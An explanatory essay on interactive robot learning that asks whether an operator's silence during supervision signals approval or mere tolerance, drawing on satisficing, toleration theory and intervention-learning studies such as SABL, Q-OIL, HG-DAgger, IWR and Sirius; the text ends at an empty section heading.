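# Tolerance versus approval: what a robot operator's silence can teach

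## What does an operator's silence mean?

Learning from interventions is a way of training a robot while it works. A person watches the robot carry out its task, takes over when its behavior gets bad enough to stop, and hands back control once she has put things right. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a rally car. The driver monitors it much as she would a car on cruise control, takes over when it starts to skid off the track, steers it back and lets go. Taking over a robot arm is more awkward because it has no steering wheel, but the arrangement is the same.

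The *operator* supervises the robot and can stop it or take control. An *intervention* is any act of stopping the robot or taking control, and a *correction* is what she then does while in control. *Silence* is a stretch of robot operation in which she could have intervened but did not. As the robot improves, she intervenes less often, so silence makes up more of each session's record. Many training methods treat the robot's behavior during silence as an example of good behavior. Whether they should depends on why the operator did not intervene.

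### Policies, values and two ways of learning

A *policy* is the learned rule a robot uses to choose an action in each situation. For a robot arm, it is often a neural network that takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs the next movement. A *value*, written Q(s, a), is a number for how well things are expected to go if the robot takes action a in situation s. If these values are reliable, taking the action with the highest Q is a good policy.

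In imitation learning, a person shows the robot what to do and the robot copies her. The simplest version, behavior cloning, collects pairs of situations and expert actions and fits a policy that predicts the action from the situation. Because the copy is never exact, a small error takes the robot somewhere the expert never went, where the policy has no examples, and the next error is larger. An algorithm called DAgger lets the robot act and then asks the expert what she would have done in every situation it reached. This works, but the expert has to answer many questions. Interventions are a compromise in which the robot still makes its own mistakes and the expert acts only where she sees a need, though she still has to stay alert.

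Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of a demonstration. A programmer writes a reward function, the robot tries different actions, and the algorithm shifts the policy toward actions that lead to more total reward. A training method can treat an operator's silence as a demonstration by copying the actions that nobody stopped, or it can turn the absence of an intervention into a score.

### Three things the operator may have thought

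Suppose a robot arm has just put a cup in a rack and the operator has done nothing. She may have thought there was no better way to do it. She may have thought it was good, without comparing it to anything. Or she may have noticed a flaw and decided it was not worth stopping the robot for.

These thoughts support different conclusions. If silence means "best available", the robot's action had a value at least as high as every alternative in that situation: Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, a′) for all a′. If it means only "not worth stopping", the action's value was at least τ, the *tolerance threshold* below which the operator intervenes: Q(s, a) ≥ τ. The *acceptable set* contains every behavior that meets this threshold, from excellent to barely passable.

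The *approval reading* treats silence as evidence that the behavior was good and should be repeated. The *tolerance reading* treats silence as evidence only that the behavior was not bad enough to stop. This is the weaker claim, and it holds whether the operator was delighted or secretly unhappy, since in either case she did not find the behavior bad enough to stop. A robot trained on the tolerance reading misses some information whenever the operator did approve, whereas a robot trained on the approval reading learns something false whenever she was only putting up with the behavior.

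An operator may also stay silent for reasons unrelated to her opinion of the robot's behavior, such as looking away or having her view of the gripper blocked. Or she may be following instructions. Under the procedure in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the operator completes the task herself for the first three to five episodes, then lets the robot explore until time runs out, even when it has gone badly off course. She steps in again from the start only after five failures in a row. An operator following this procedure may sit through an episode she considers hopeless, so her silence shouldn't be read as a judgment of any kind. From here on, the operator is assumed to be attentive, able to see what the robot does, and free to step in when she thinks she should, so her silence does reflect a judgment.

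### The cup and the rack

A small example shows how the readings differ. A robot can put a cup in a rack in five ways, A to E, with values 10, 8, 6, 4 and 0. A might be a single clean movement into the slot, C a clumsier one that bumps the neighboring plate, and E a dropped cup. The operator herself would do B. Intervening carries a penalty of 3 for the effort of reaching for the controls, the lost time and the risk of fumbling the handover. She can tell early which way the robot is going, and she intervenes only when the improvement would exceed this penalty, that is, when 8 minus the robot's value is more than 3.

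| Robot's behavior | Value | Gain if she does B instead | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −2 | silent |
| B | 8 | 0 | silent |
| C | 6 | 2 | silent |
| D | 4 | 4 | intervenes |
| E | 0 | 8 | intervenes |

An *intervention rule* is a model of how the operator decides whether to step in, and this one is among the simplest. Rearranging it gives a tolerance threshold of 8 − 3 = 5, and the acceptable set is A, B and C.

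Silence can't mean "best available", because the operator was silent both on Monday, when the robot did A, and on Tuesday, when it did C. Each would have to be at least as good as the other, which would make them equal, but they are 4 apart. "Good" fits better, though mostly because nobody has said where good begins. It fits A and B, and it fits C if 6 counts as good. "At least 5" is correct for all three but does not distinguish between them.

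The threshold also depends on how much of a burden stepping in is for the operator. If that burden were 1 instead of 3, her threshold would rise to 7 and she would stop C. If it were 5, her threshold would fall to 3 and she would let D pass as well. Her preferences among the five ways are the same in all these cases. Real operators do differ in when they step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), for instance, experts gave a robot more time than novices did. The rule in the example is a reasoning aid and is not meant to describe real operators.

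### No button for praise

When the robot does A, it does better than the operator would have done herself, and she might well want to tell it so. If the interface only lets her take control, she can't, and since A gives her no reason to take control, she stays silent. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) examines supervision by emergency stop, which allows even less, since the operator can halt the robot but cannot show it what to do instead. In both cases, her silence can mean that the robot's behavior was anything from excellent to barely passable.

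Silence has a different meaning when the trainer can also give rewards. *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, by Peng, Loftin and colleagues, starts from dog training, where the trainer can give a treat, utter a stern "no", or do neither. Doing neither could mean that the dog should try something else or keep going. Ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to this ambiguity because it handles a reward of zero like any other number. The same zero can make an action more or less frequent, depending on the algorithm's learned estimate of the reward.

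Peng and colleagues propose a probabilistic model instead. The trainer first judges whether an action agrees with the policy she has in mind. If it does, she stays silent with probability µ⁺ and otherwise gives a reward. If it does not, she stays silent with probability µ⁻ and otherwise punishes. The full model also includes a probability that she misjudges the action, which can be left at zero here. A trainer with µ⁺ = 0.1 and µ⁻ = 0.9 rewards nearly every correct action and seldom punishes. Her silence is nine times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one, so a learner should treat it as evidence that the action was wrong. If the two values are swapped, silence is equally strong evidence that the action was right. Peng and colleagues conclude that the correct inference from missing feedback depends on the trainer's strategy, and one of their two algorithms estimates that strategy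 along with the behavior she wants.

They had rewards and punishments in mind, but the same arithmetic applies to a robot whose operator can only take over. She has no reward to give, so µ⁺ is fixed at 1, meaning she stays silent after every correct action. Silence can then never count against an action, which gives the approval reading some support. But the model has only two kinds of action, correct and incorrect, and the cup example has five. There the probability of silence is 1 for A, B and C, and 0 for D and E. Silence therefore rules out D and E but leaves the odds between A and C unchanged, at least for an operator whose rule is as sharp as this one.

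### Satisficing

The idea that people only sort options into acceptable and unacceptable comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who set it out in 1955. He named it *satisficing* in a 1956 paper, where he argued that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not in general optimize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality* defines satisficing as considering the available options until one meets a threshold fixed in advance, called the aspiration level.

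Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), uses the example of someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. He then raises the obvious objection that $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, yet any sensible person would rather have $25,000. He gives two replies. Offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller never chooses between the two and only decides whether to accept the current one. Or additional money may matter less and less to her, in which case a two-step scale fairly approximates what she cares about.

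Both replies defend the same yes-or-no rule, but they have opposite consequences for a robot. If the second reply describes the operator, the differences among A, B and C hardly matter to her, so there is no hidden ranking to recover and a robot that copied whatever she let pass would satisfy her. Spencer and colleagues describe roughly this situation, in which a task has several ways to succeed and the user "doesn't really care to distinguish" among them. If the first reply describes her, she has a definite ranking, but it never shows because the robot presents one behavior at a time and she can only let it continue or stop it. The cup example assumes the first reply, with a real gap between 10 and 6, but for an actual task somebody would have to find out which reply is true.

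A threshold need not be a sign of laziness, either. In an appendix, Simon shows that even a fully informed seller should use one, each day accepting any offer above the price she can expect to get by waiting. The operator's threshold of 5 has the same form, since it is the 8 she would get by stepping in minus the 3 she loses by doing so. Simon adds that computing the ideal cutoff requires nearly complete knowledge of future offers, and that a real seller will start high and adjust as offers come in.

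That adjustment makes it harder to learn from silence. Simon suggests, as what he calls a vague principle, that aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. An operator who has watched the robot do A twenty times may lose patience with C, which she let pass in the first hour. She may also have more than one standard. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, note that Simon came to think it more realistic to set a separate level for each attribute, such as a house's price and its floor size. An operator could likewise have one minimum for speed and another for how gently the gripper handles the cup, which the single value Q in the example leaves out.

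### Toleration

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Toleration*, a person tolerates something only if she considers it wrong or bad. Without that objection, she is indifferent to it or affirms it. She must also have a reason to accept it anyway, one that outweighs the objection without removing it. Toleration reaches its limit when the reasons for rejection become stronger than the reasons for acceptance. It must also be voluntary, so someone who is powerless against what she rejects endures it rather than tolerates it.

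The structure in the entry fits the operator quite well, though the entry mostly concerns religion and politics, where far more is at stake. Her objection to C is that it is 2 worse than what she would have done, and her reason to accept it is that stepping in costs 3. With D the objection grows to 4 and outweighs that reason. Her reason is one of convenience, but the entry allows for pragmatic reasons. It describes a form of toleration in which an authority lets a minority be because this is the least burdensome option.

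On this account there are three regions: what a person agrees with, what she finds wrong but tolerable, and what she finds intolerable. In the cup example, A and B fall in the first region, C in the second, and D and E in the third. An intervention shows anyone who reads the record where the boundary between C and D is. She is silent about both B and C, so the record doesn't show where her agreement ends and her toleration begins.

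## When do people step in, and when do they stay silent?

The operator in the cup example follows an invented rule with a sharp cutoff at 5. Real people are less consistent, and it takes experiments to measure how much less. In older experiments, people trained a simulated animal with rewards and punishments. In a few recent experiments, people took over from a robot, which is closer to the operator's situation, but the samples are small.

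### A trainer who never praises

Peng and colleagues' trainer stays silent with probability µ⁺ after an action she considers correct and with probability µ⁻ after one she considers wrong. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, spell out what happens when she also misjudges actions with probability ε. A correct action can then meet silence in two ways: she recognizes it and withholds the reward, or she takes it for a wrong one and withholds the punishment. Adding up the two ways for each kind of action gives

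P(silence | correct action) = (1 − ε)µ⁺ + εµ⁻

P(silence | wrong action) = εµ⁺ + (1 − ε)µ⁻

If µ⁺ and µ⁻ are equal, both lines give the same probability and silence carries no information. A trainer who never praises has µ⁺ = 1. If she punishes nine out of ten actions she considers wrong (µ⁻ = 0.1) and misjudges one action in ten (ε = 0.1), silence follows a correct action with probability 0.91 and a wrong one with probability 0.19, so it is 4.8 times as likely after a correct action.

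Loftin and colleagues built a learning algorithm called SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) on these formulas. It starts by giving every action the same probability of being the one the trainer wants. After each attempt, it multiplies each action's probability by the chance of getting that feedback if that action were the right one, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The next time the situation comes up, it takes the most likely action.

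Suppose the cup robot learns this way from the trainer just described. Each of the five ways starts at 20%. The robot happens to try C first, and the operator, who finds C acceptable, does nothing. C rises to 54% and the other four drop to 11% each, so the robot does C again. After three silences, C is at 96%. A is below 1%, even though the operator would like it better and the robot has never tried it.

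The arithmetic is correct. The problem is the assumption that each situation has exactly one correct action, which makes any evidence for C evidence against A. Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that in their model one action can be more likely than another to be correct, but not more correct. The assumption does no harm in the task they used to test the model, where a dog has to run toward a rat and only one direction is right.

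SABL needs µ⁺ and µ⁻ in advance, and in practice nobody knows them. A second algorithm, I-SABL (the I stands for "inferring"), treats both as unknowns between 0 and 1 and estimates them from the training record along with the desired behavior. For each situation it picks the action with the highest total of

α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

α is the weight of one piece of explicit feedback. β, the weight of one silence, is positive if this trainer tends to be silent after correct actions and negative if she tends to be silent after wrong ones. If the algorithm knew exactly the habits of the trainer who never praises, one silence from her would count about 0.7 times as much as an explicit reward.

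To find β, the algorithm first has to learn the right action in some situations from explicit feedback, and then check how often the trainer was silent in those situations. For a robot operator who can only take over, µ⁺ is 1, so the algorithm only has to find µ⁻. This is harder than before, because µ⁻ is the share of wrong actions that she lets pass, and a record of interventions and silences doesn't show which silences followed wrong actions.

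### What trainers do when they have a choice

In online experiments by Loftin and colleagues, participants taught a cartoon dog to chase rats away from a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points along the edges of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. Participants could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and they decided when the training was finished. One group consisted of volunteers from a university and dog-training forums. Another came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay.

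The researchers sorted the sessions by whether the participant gave explicit feedback for more than half of the correct actions, and by whether she did so for more than half of the wrong ones.

| Strategy | Usual response to a correct action | Usual response to a wrong action | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | reward | punishment | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | reward | silence | 125 | 59 |
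| Punishment-focused | silence | punishment | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | silence | silence | 3 | 10 |

The last column totals the sessions with four different pictures (a dog, a robot, a snake and an arrow), excluding those in which the learner got less than half of the behavior right. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, an earlier report by the same group (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues), gives the volunteer figures as numbers of participants. Only 169 people took part in those two studies, so the 227 must be sessions.

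A robot operator who can only take over has to act as a punishment-focused trainer. When people could choose how to teach, they taught that way in 10 of 746 sessions. The most common strategy among the volunteers was the opposite, in which silence counts against the action. The experiments therefore contain hardly any data on silence from punishment-focused trainers, and they suggest that supervision by takeover imposes a way of teaching that few people would choose.

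In the first volunteer study, people with more experience with dogs used the reward-focused strategy more often, as dog trainers commonly do. The picture on the screen made no statistically significant difference to their strategy. Most people kept the same strategy throughout a session. When the researchers split each session of the first study in half and classified the halves separately, the two matched in 84.7% of cases. The most common change, in 6.9% of sessions, was from reward-focused to balanced. Loftin and colleagues suspect that once the dog mostly did the right thing, these trainers began to single out its mistakes. If so, their silence after a wrong action changed meaning partway through training.

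People also wrongly rewarded or punished some actions. Volunteers did so for 8.5% of the actions they responded to, and the Mechanical Turk workers who trained a dog or a robot did so for 3.4%. Some of these errors were accidental, as one participant admitted to hitting the wrong buttons at first. Nobody can compute an error rate for silences this way, because a silence doesn't show what the trainer was thinking.

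The two volunteer studies also compared the algorithms. In the first, 71 of 126 participants finished at least one session. A version of SABL that ignored silence reached a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions, while two algorithms that added up feedback as numbers did so in 17% and 19%. In the second, 26 of 43 participants finished a session. I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%, and the two differed only in whether they learned from silence. Most of these participants were dog trainers with a reward-focused strategy, though, so I-SABL mainly learned that silence meant "wrong".

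The evidence for other strategies comes only from simulated trainers. Loftin and colleagues varied µ⁺ and µ⁻ from 0 to 0.8 and found that I-SABL's advantage over SABL grew as the strategy became more lopsided, and that the two did about equally well when it was balanced. The simulated trainers followed the same formulas as the algorithms, so this tests whether the inference works when the model is true.

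### No news is good news, with a catch

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues directly tested whether a learner should read silence as good or bad. They showed 26 people recorded games of Pac-Man, in which a character eats pellets in a maze while avoiding a ghost. The character paused after each move, and the viewer could press one key for "correct action", another for "bad action", or neither. On average, viewers were silent 30% of the time.

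A program then learned the game over 1,000 rounds with the help of these judgments. For every move it took the number of good judgments minus the number of bad ones, Δ, and computed the probability that the move was good as

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where C = 0.7 is the assumed reliability of the teacher. With no judgments this gives 50%, with one good judgment 70%, and with two 84%. The program multiplied the result by its own preference for the move, which it had learned from the score. Unlike in SABL, each move has its own probability, so two moves in the same situation can both be good.

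This suited human teachers. The programs they taught averaged 462 points on one board and 413 on another. Programs taught by a simulated teacher, which knew one winning strategy and marked every departure from it as bad, averaged 444 and 372. Cederborg and colleagues examined the judgments and found that the simulated teacher had marked moves from other winning strategies as bad. The human viewers had approved of several good strategies, as one would expect if people judge whether a move is good enough for the purpose.

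To test silence, the researchers took the same judgments and counted the silent moves as good in one version and as bad in another. Counting them as good worked best on both boards. The researchers then showed the viewers the same games in mirror image, so that the games wouldn't be recognized. This time, they told half the viewers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean he had made no mistake, and the other half that he would take it to mean he could have done better. Even with the second half, the program did better when it counted silence as good.

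A further check by Cederborg and colleagues removes much of this result's support for the approval reading. They marked every move in the recordings as good, including those the viewers had condemned, and this worked significantly better than marking every move as bad. The recorded moves were better than random ones: a random player almost always dies, while the experimenters who played the recorded games won some of them. A program that knows nothing yet therefore benefits from preferring any recorded move to one it has never seen, whatever the viewers thought of the recorded move.

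A robot first trained on demonstrations also acts better than at random, so copying the actions its operator didn't stop can help even if the operator's silence carries no information. Improvement after training on silence is therefore weak evidence about what the silence meant.

The instructions mattered too. Viewers who heard that silence would count as "no mistake" produced worse data than they had before, with averages of 447 and 371. They were told to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better, to stay silent when he did reasonably well, and to press "correct" only for the best move. This may have led them to press "bad" for adequate moves, though the published scores aren't enough to tell. The opposite instruction changed little, with averages of 459 and 410. In their conclusion, Cederborg and colleagues raise the possibility that silence means different things depending on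 the teacher, such as an action that is all right but maybe not the best, a bad action that isn't a critical mistake, or nothing useful. They left that for later work.

### Operators react to stalled progress

A person who rewards and punishes a dog judges one move at a time. A robot arm makes several small movements every second, and its operator may not judge each one. Researchers who simulate operators have often assumed that they do. In some simulations, the operator steps in when the current action is sufficiently worse than the best one, while in others a takeover becomes gradually more probable as the action gets worse (a probit rule). The cup example uses the same kind of rule.

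*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) compared this assumption with what people do. Eight people familiar with remote control of robots each supervised a simulated arm on three manipulation tasks while it learned. They watched it on two camera views and could take over at any time with a hand controller. The 24 runs contain about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 time steps.

To measure how good each action was, the researchers trained a separate policy for each task until it worked well. From it they obtained Q*(s, a), the value of an action if everything afterwards goes as well as possible, and V*(s), the value of the situation under the same assumption. The ratio of Q* to V*, which measures how close the robot's action was to the best available one, was nearly the same whether or not operators took over. This suggests they weren't reacting to poor actions. The change in V* over the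 preceding steps did differ, and before a takeover V* had typically stopped rising or had begun to fall.

The way Q* works may partly explain the first result. When the robot earns a reward only for finishing, a situation n steps from the end has a value of about γⁿ, where γ is a discount slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a clumsy action that adds three steps lowers the value by about 3%, because Q* is calculated as if the robot will act flawlessly from then on. An operator has no reason to assume this, since she is watching a robot that has just been clumsy and may well continue to be. She can judge that better from the trend of the last few seconds than from any single movement. The cup example avoids this problem only because A to E are whole ways of placing the cup.

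The intervention rule that Teegavarapu and colleagues derive from this has two cases:

P(operator intervenes) = α if V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ, and β otherwise

The difference is the progress over the last k steps, and δ is the least progress the operator tolerates. The probabilities α and β allow for chance and come from the rates in the human data. The researchers tried windows k of 1 to 32 steps and thresholds δ from −0.5 to 0.5, and chose the pair that best predicted the recorded interventions. They used the same pair for all tasks and participants.

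To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, let γ be 0.99, k be 10 and δ be 0.02. A robot 100 steps from the end is in a situation worth 0.37. If it works at full speed for ten steps, the value rises by 0.04, and the simulated operator has no reason to step in. At half speed the value rises by only 0.019, which is less than δ, so the simulated operator becomes likely to step in. With only 20 steps left, a robot at half speed gains 0.04 in ten steps, which is above δ. A fixed δ therefore makes the simulated operator tolerate slower work near the end of a task. The study doesn't report whether real operators do the same.

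### How well the progress rule fits

The researchers used human data they had set aside to compare the progress rule with a rule based on poor single actions and with random guessing at the right overall rate. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and recall is the share of real interventions the rule predicted.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | 0.175 | 0.606 |
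| Poor single action | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| Random guessing | 0.084 | 0.084 |

The progress rule is the best predictor of the three, but it is still a poor one. The operator did nothing at more than four out of five time steps where the rule predicted an intervention.

These figures can also be used to roughly estimate how strong silence is as evidence. The precision of random guessing equals the share of time steps at which people intervened, 8.4%. Combined with the first row, this means that people were silent at 82.5% of the stalled time steps and about 95% of the others. Silence at a single time step is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely when the robot is making progress as when it is stalled, far below the 4.8 for the trainer who never praises. The comparison is a little unfair because people need a moment to react and a single takeover ends a stall, so a long silence is stronger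 evidence than a short one. But treating each time step without an intervention as a separate endorsement means counting very weak evidence many times over.

The second test checked whether the simulated operator leads to the same conclusions as real ones. Four people supervised six learning methods on two tasks, for 48 runs, and the researchers ranked the methods by their final success rate. Two of the six were versions of the paper's own algorithm. Replacing the people with the progress rule produced the same ranking, while the two rival rules produced rankings that matched it less closely. A random ordering of six methods would match only once in 720 times, so the match is probably not due to chance. But this is a single ranking from four people, and a simulated operator can rank methods correctly while being wrong about most individual takeovers.

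Teegavarapu and colleagues briefed their participants on an intervention protocol, and describe participants as stepping in when they judged the robot's behavior unsuccessful or its progress insufficient. If the briefing used similar words, people intervened on stalled progress partly because they had been asked to, which is another reason for caution. However, the pattern held for all eight participants and every task.

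In the cup example, the operator steps in when she would do enough better than the robot. In the experiment's recordings, however, the human action had a higher value than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant, and 30.1% of the stretches under human control moved the task backwards. An operator's threshold for stepping in may therefore reflect the improvement she hopes to make, which can be much larger than the one she achieves.

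### Waiting to see where the arm goes

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) examined how people intervene when a robot moves toward the wrong place without stalling. Each of the 120 participants watched a robot arm put colored shapes into holes of the same color, 64 times in about an hour, and could push the arm by hand at any time. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following prepared paths, some of which led to the wrong hole or to a spot beside the right one. People intervened in 3,585 of 7,435 recorded placements.

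The researchers trained a neural network to predict whether and when a person would intervene, using seven features of the arm's motion. These included how directly the arm was heading for the right hole, how steadily it kept its direction, how far it still had to go, how early an observer could guess its target, and how efficient its path had been so far. For comparison, they trained a second network on path efficiency alone, the usual basis for models of human corrections. The network with all seven features predicted interventions better, especially when the data included late ones.

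Wang and colleagues then removed the features one at a time, and no single removal made predictions drastically worse. Removing the efficiency measure worsened predictions for the sets that included later interventions, and removing the heading toward the hole worsened them for interventions in the first 80% or 90% of the path. Removing the remaining distance to the goal mostly improved predictions. The researchers infer that people care less about how far the arm still has to go than about whether it moves as they expect.

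This doesn't contradict the finding about stalled progress, because distance at one moment doesn't measure progress. An arm moving away from the hole is making no progress, however close it is. The features also overlap, so the network can partly compensate for a missing one with the others, and a small loss doesn't prove that people ignore the missing feature. Wang and colleagues agree with the *Q-OIL* study that an operator's decision depends on recent history as well as the present moment. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of history, because both networks received the whole path.

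We can learn more about what silence means from how late people stepped in. Early interventions made up only 6.5% of the data, too few to analyze separately, and many participants waited until the arm had almost arrived. When an operator took over, she had usually watched most of the path without doing anything. She was waiting to see where the arm would go, so her silence until then was hardly a judgment of the movement.

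An intervention also ends a silence, and Wang and colleagues asked whether its timing helps a robot work out which hole the person has in mind. For interventions in the first 90% of the path, timing helped at the start of a push, when the robot knew only where the person had grabbed the arm and which way she was moving it. When the researchers added later interventions, the estimate with timing became worse than the estimate from the push alone. Timing also didn't help once the robot could use the point where the person let go, because people let go almost exactly at the right hole. The result might be different in a task where the correction doesn't reveal the goal so plainly.

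### A better robot gets less patience

The robot's competence also affects when people intervene. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 60 participants in the same shape-placing task. Left alone, the robot would have succeeded in 25% of its placements for half of the participants and 75% for the other half. The researchers also varied the robot's motion, which could be *predictable*, taking the short, efficient path; *legible*, exaggerating its direction so that an observer can tell the target early; or *illegible*, starting toward a hole it wasn't going to use.

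They expected people to trust the better robot more and so to let it go further before stepping in. The opposite happened.

| | Robot that succeeds 25% of the time | Robot that succeeds 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people let pass | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people interrupted | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Path left at intervention, predictable motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| Path left at intervention, legible motion | 4.4% | 16.1% |

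Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect much of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but wait with a poor one until it is clearly about to fail. This fits Simon's idea that aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find. Fatigue may also explain the difference. By the averages in the table, people had to push the poor robot about 43 times in a session and the good robot about 20 times. A greater burden would lower the threshold, as in the cup example. But people let more failures pass in the first half of the session than in the second, and fatigue would have the opposite effect.

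The legibility of the motion mattered less. It had no significant effect on how accurately people predicted success or failure, and there was no sign that legible motion by itself made them intervene earlier. When the motion was illegible, no difference appeared between when people intervened with the good robot and with the poor one.

How strongly an unstopped placement suggests success depends on how often the robot fails, as well as on the operator's patience. The poor robot was bound to fail in 48 of 64 placements. At the average rates in the table, people let about 5 of these failures pass, along with nearly 16 successes, so roughly a quarter of the placements they didn't stop were failures. For the good robot, which was bound to fail in 16 placements, the share is about 1%.

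The paper reports shares of 4.1% for the poor robot and 7.1% for the good one, and it advises researchers to be more careful about reading silence as endorsement when the robot is competent. But the paper's other averages clearly point the other way. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, it seems safer to rely on those averages and put less trust in silence about a robot that mostly fails.

### What kind of threshold?

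These results are hard to reconcile with a single threshold τ that is the same for every person and every action. The competence study suggests that the threshold moves with the quality of the robot. If it also moves within one person as her robot improves, her silence indicates better behavior late in training than early on, and a method that treats the two the same mixes different standards. However, each participant in that study saw only one robot, which never improved, so the shift over time is a conjecture.

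The threshold also seems to apply to a stretch of behavior. Under the progress rule, silence means at most that the robot gained about δ over the last k steps. Some actions in that stretch may have been worth less than τ, since one bad movement among nine good ones goes unnoticed. The acceptable set can then include a worse behavior and exclude a better one. In the cup example, C bumps the neighboring plate but passes because it keeps moving toward the rack. A robot that stops for two seconds to line the cup up perfectly, on its way to doing A, makes no visible progress, so the operator may take over just before it achieves the best result.

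It is harder to say how much people differ. In the competence study, participants with the good robot interrupted 9.8% of its successes on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, so some must have interrupted many and others hardly any. Participants with the poor robot let 11.3% of its failures pass on average, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points. The study of operator expertise found that experts and novices also differ. The *Q-OIL* rule uses the same k and δ for all eight participants, so it does not estimate how much each person tolerates.

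None of the three takeover studies reports asking operators to rate the behavior they had let pass. Participants in the competence study filled in questionnaires at the end, but these asked about trust, workload, usability and whether the robot seemed to have a mind of its own, not about particular placements.

The Pac-Man study came closest to separating approval from tolerance, almost by accident. Thirteen of its viewers judged the same moves twice. The first time, they used the keys as they liked. The second time, they were told to mark the best moves as correct, mark moves that could have been better as bad, and stay silent about reasonably good ones. For each move that met with silence the first time, the second judgment would show what that silence had covered. But Cederborg and colleagues published only the scores of the programs that learned from the judgments.

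## What happens when a robot copies the behavior nobody stopped?

The most direct way to treat silence as approval is to add the robot's own actions to its training data. While an operator supervises, a computer records each situation, the action that followed, and whether she or the robot chose it. Engineers then retrain the policy on this recording by behavior cloning, so the robot learns to copy the operator's actions where she took over and to repeat its own where she stayed silent.

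People can train a robot to copy the actions its operator didn't stop without thinking of silence as praise. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) write in *MILE* that when people choose not to intervene, the robot's actions were "already good enough", which could mean approval or tolerance. But behavior cloning pulls the policy toward every recorded action, whether the operator admired it or put up with it.

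### One recording, three training sets

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, leave silence out. HG stands for "human-gated", because the human decides when control changes hands. The situations an expert considers safe form what they call the *permitted set*. A gate g equals 0 while the robot is inside this set and 1 once it has left, and the expert drives whenever g is 1. The new training data from a session are

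{(what the robot observed, what the expert did) : g = 1}

The robot's own actions inside the permitted set never enter the data. Kelly and colleagues tested this approach on a car that had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. The car started with 10,000 expert actions and received 2,000 more in each of the next four rounds. It received fewer in the fifth because it drove well enough that the expert had less to correct. In simulation, it learned faster and more steadily than with DAgger or plain behavior cloning, as measured by how often it left the road or hit something.

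Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, saw a danger in discarding the robot's actions. A policy retrained without them can change a great deal from one session to the next and start making new mistakes in places where nobody has corrected it. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), sorts the recording into correction steps (s_I, a_I) and the robot's own steps (s_R, a_R). It draws equally many from each pile and fits the policy π to both by minimizing

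‖π(s_I) − a_I‖² + ‖π(s_R) − a_R‖²

If a recording has 1,000 correction steps and 9,000 robot steps, IWR counts each correction step nine times as much as a robot step. It treats the moments just before a takeover like any other robot steps, so it also copies some of the mistakes that provoked the takeover. But copying the robot's own actions also leads the robot back to the places where it has corrections to draw on.

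The derivation of IWR is closer to the tolerance reading than the procedure is. Mandlekar and colleagues treat the operator as someone who edits the training data so as to maximize

E_q[log R(τ)] − KL(q ‖ p)

Here q is the distribution of recordings after her interventions, p is the distribution the policy would produce alone, and R(τ) is the total reward of a recording τ. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from p. An intervention is worthwhile if it raises the first term by more than the second. This resembles the cup operator's rule, with distance from the current policy in place of the burden of stepping in. An action she leaves alone may not be good, because correcting it might not have improved the recording enough. The next step of the derivation fits the policy to the edited recordings by behavior cloning, which treats good actions and tolerated ones alike.

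Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, do treat the moments before a takeover separately. Their system, Sirius, sorts every step into one of four classes: demonstration, correction, pre-intervention and ordinary robot action. Pre-intervention means the last 15 robot actions before a takeover, about two seconds, which was the average reaction time of their operator. Each step in class c then gets the weight

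w(c) = P*(c) / P(c)

where P(c) is the share of the class in the recording and P*(c) the share it should have in training. Liu and colleagues set P* to one half for corrections and to zero for pre-intervention steps. Demonstrations keep their original share, and ordinary robot actions get whatever remains.

The table compares the methods on an invented dataset. The second column gives the shares in the dataset, and the other columns give the weight of a single step.

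| Part of the dataset | Share | HG-DAgger | IWR | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 1 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Silence | 65% | 0 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Last two seconds before a takeover | 5% | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Corrections | 10% | 1 | 5 | 5 |

In this case, Sirius weights each correction step about eleven times as heavily as a silent step, but silent steps still make up 30% of the training signal because there are so many of them.

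The two-second cut suits an operator who reacts as soon as she sees a mistake. Participants in the study of correction timing often waited until the arm had almost reached the wrong hole. With operators like these, the cut would remove only the end of the mistake, and the rest would go into the training set as acceptable behavior.

### What the silent stretches add

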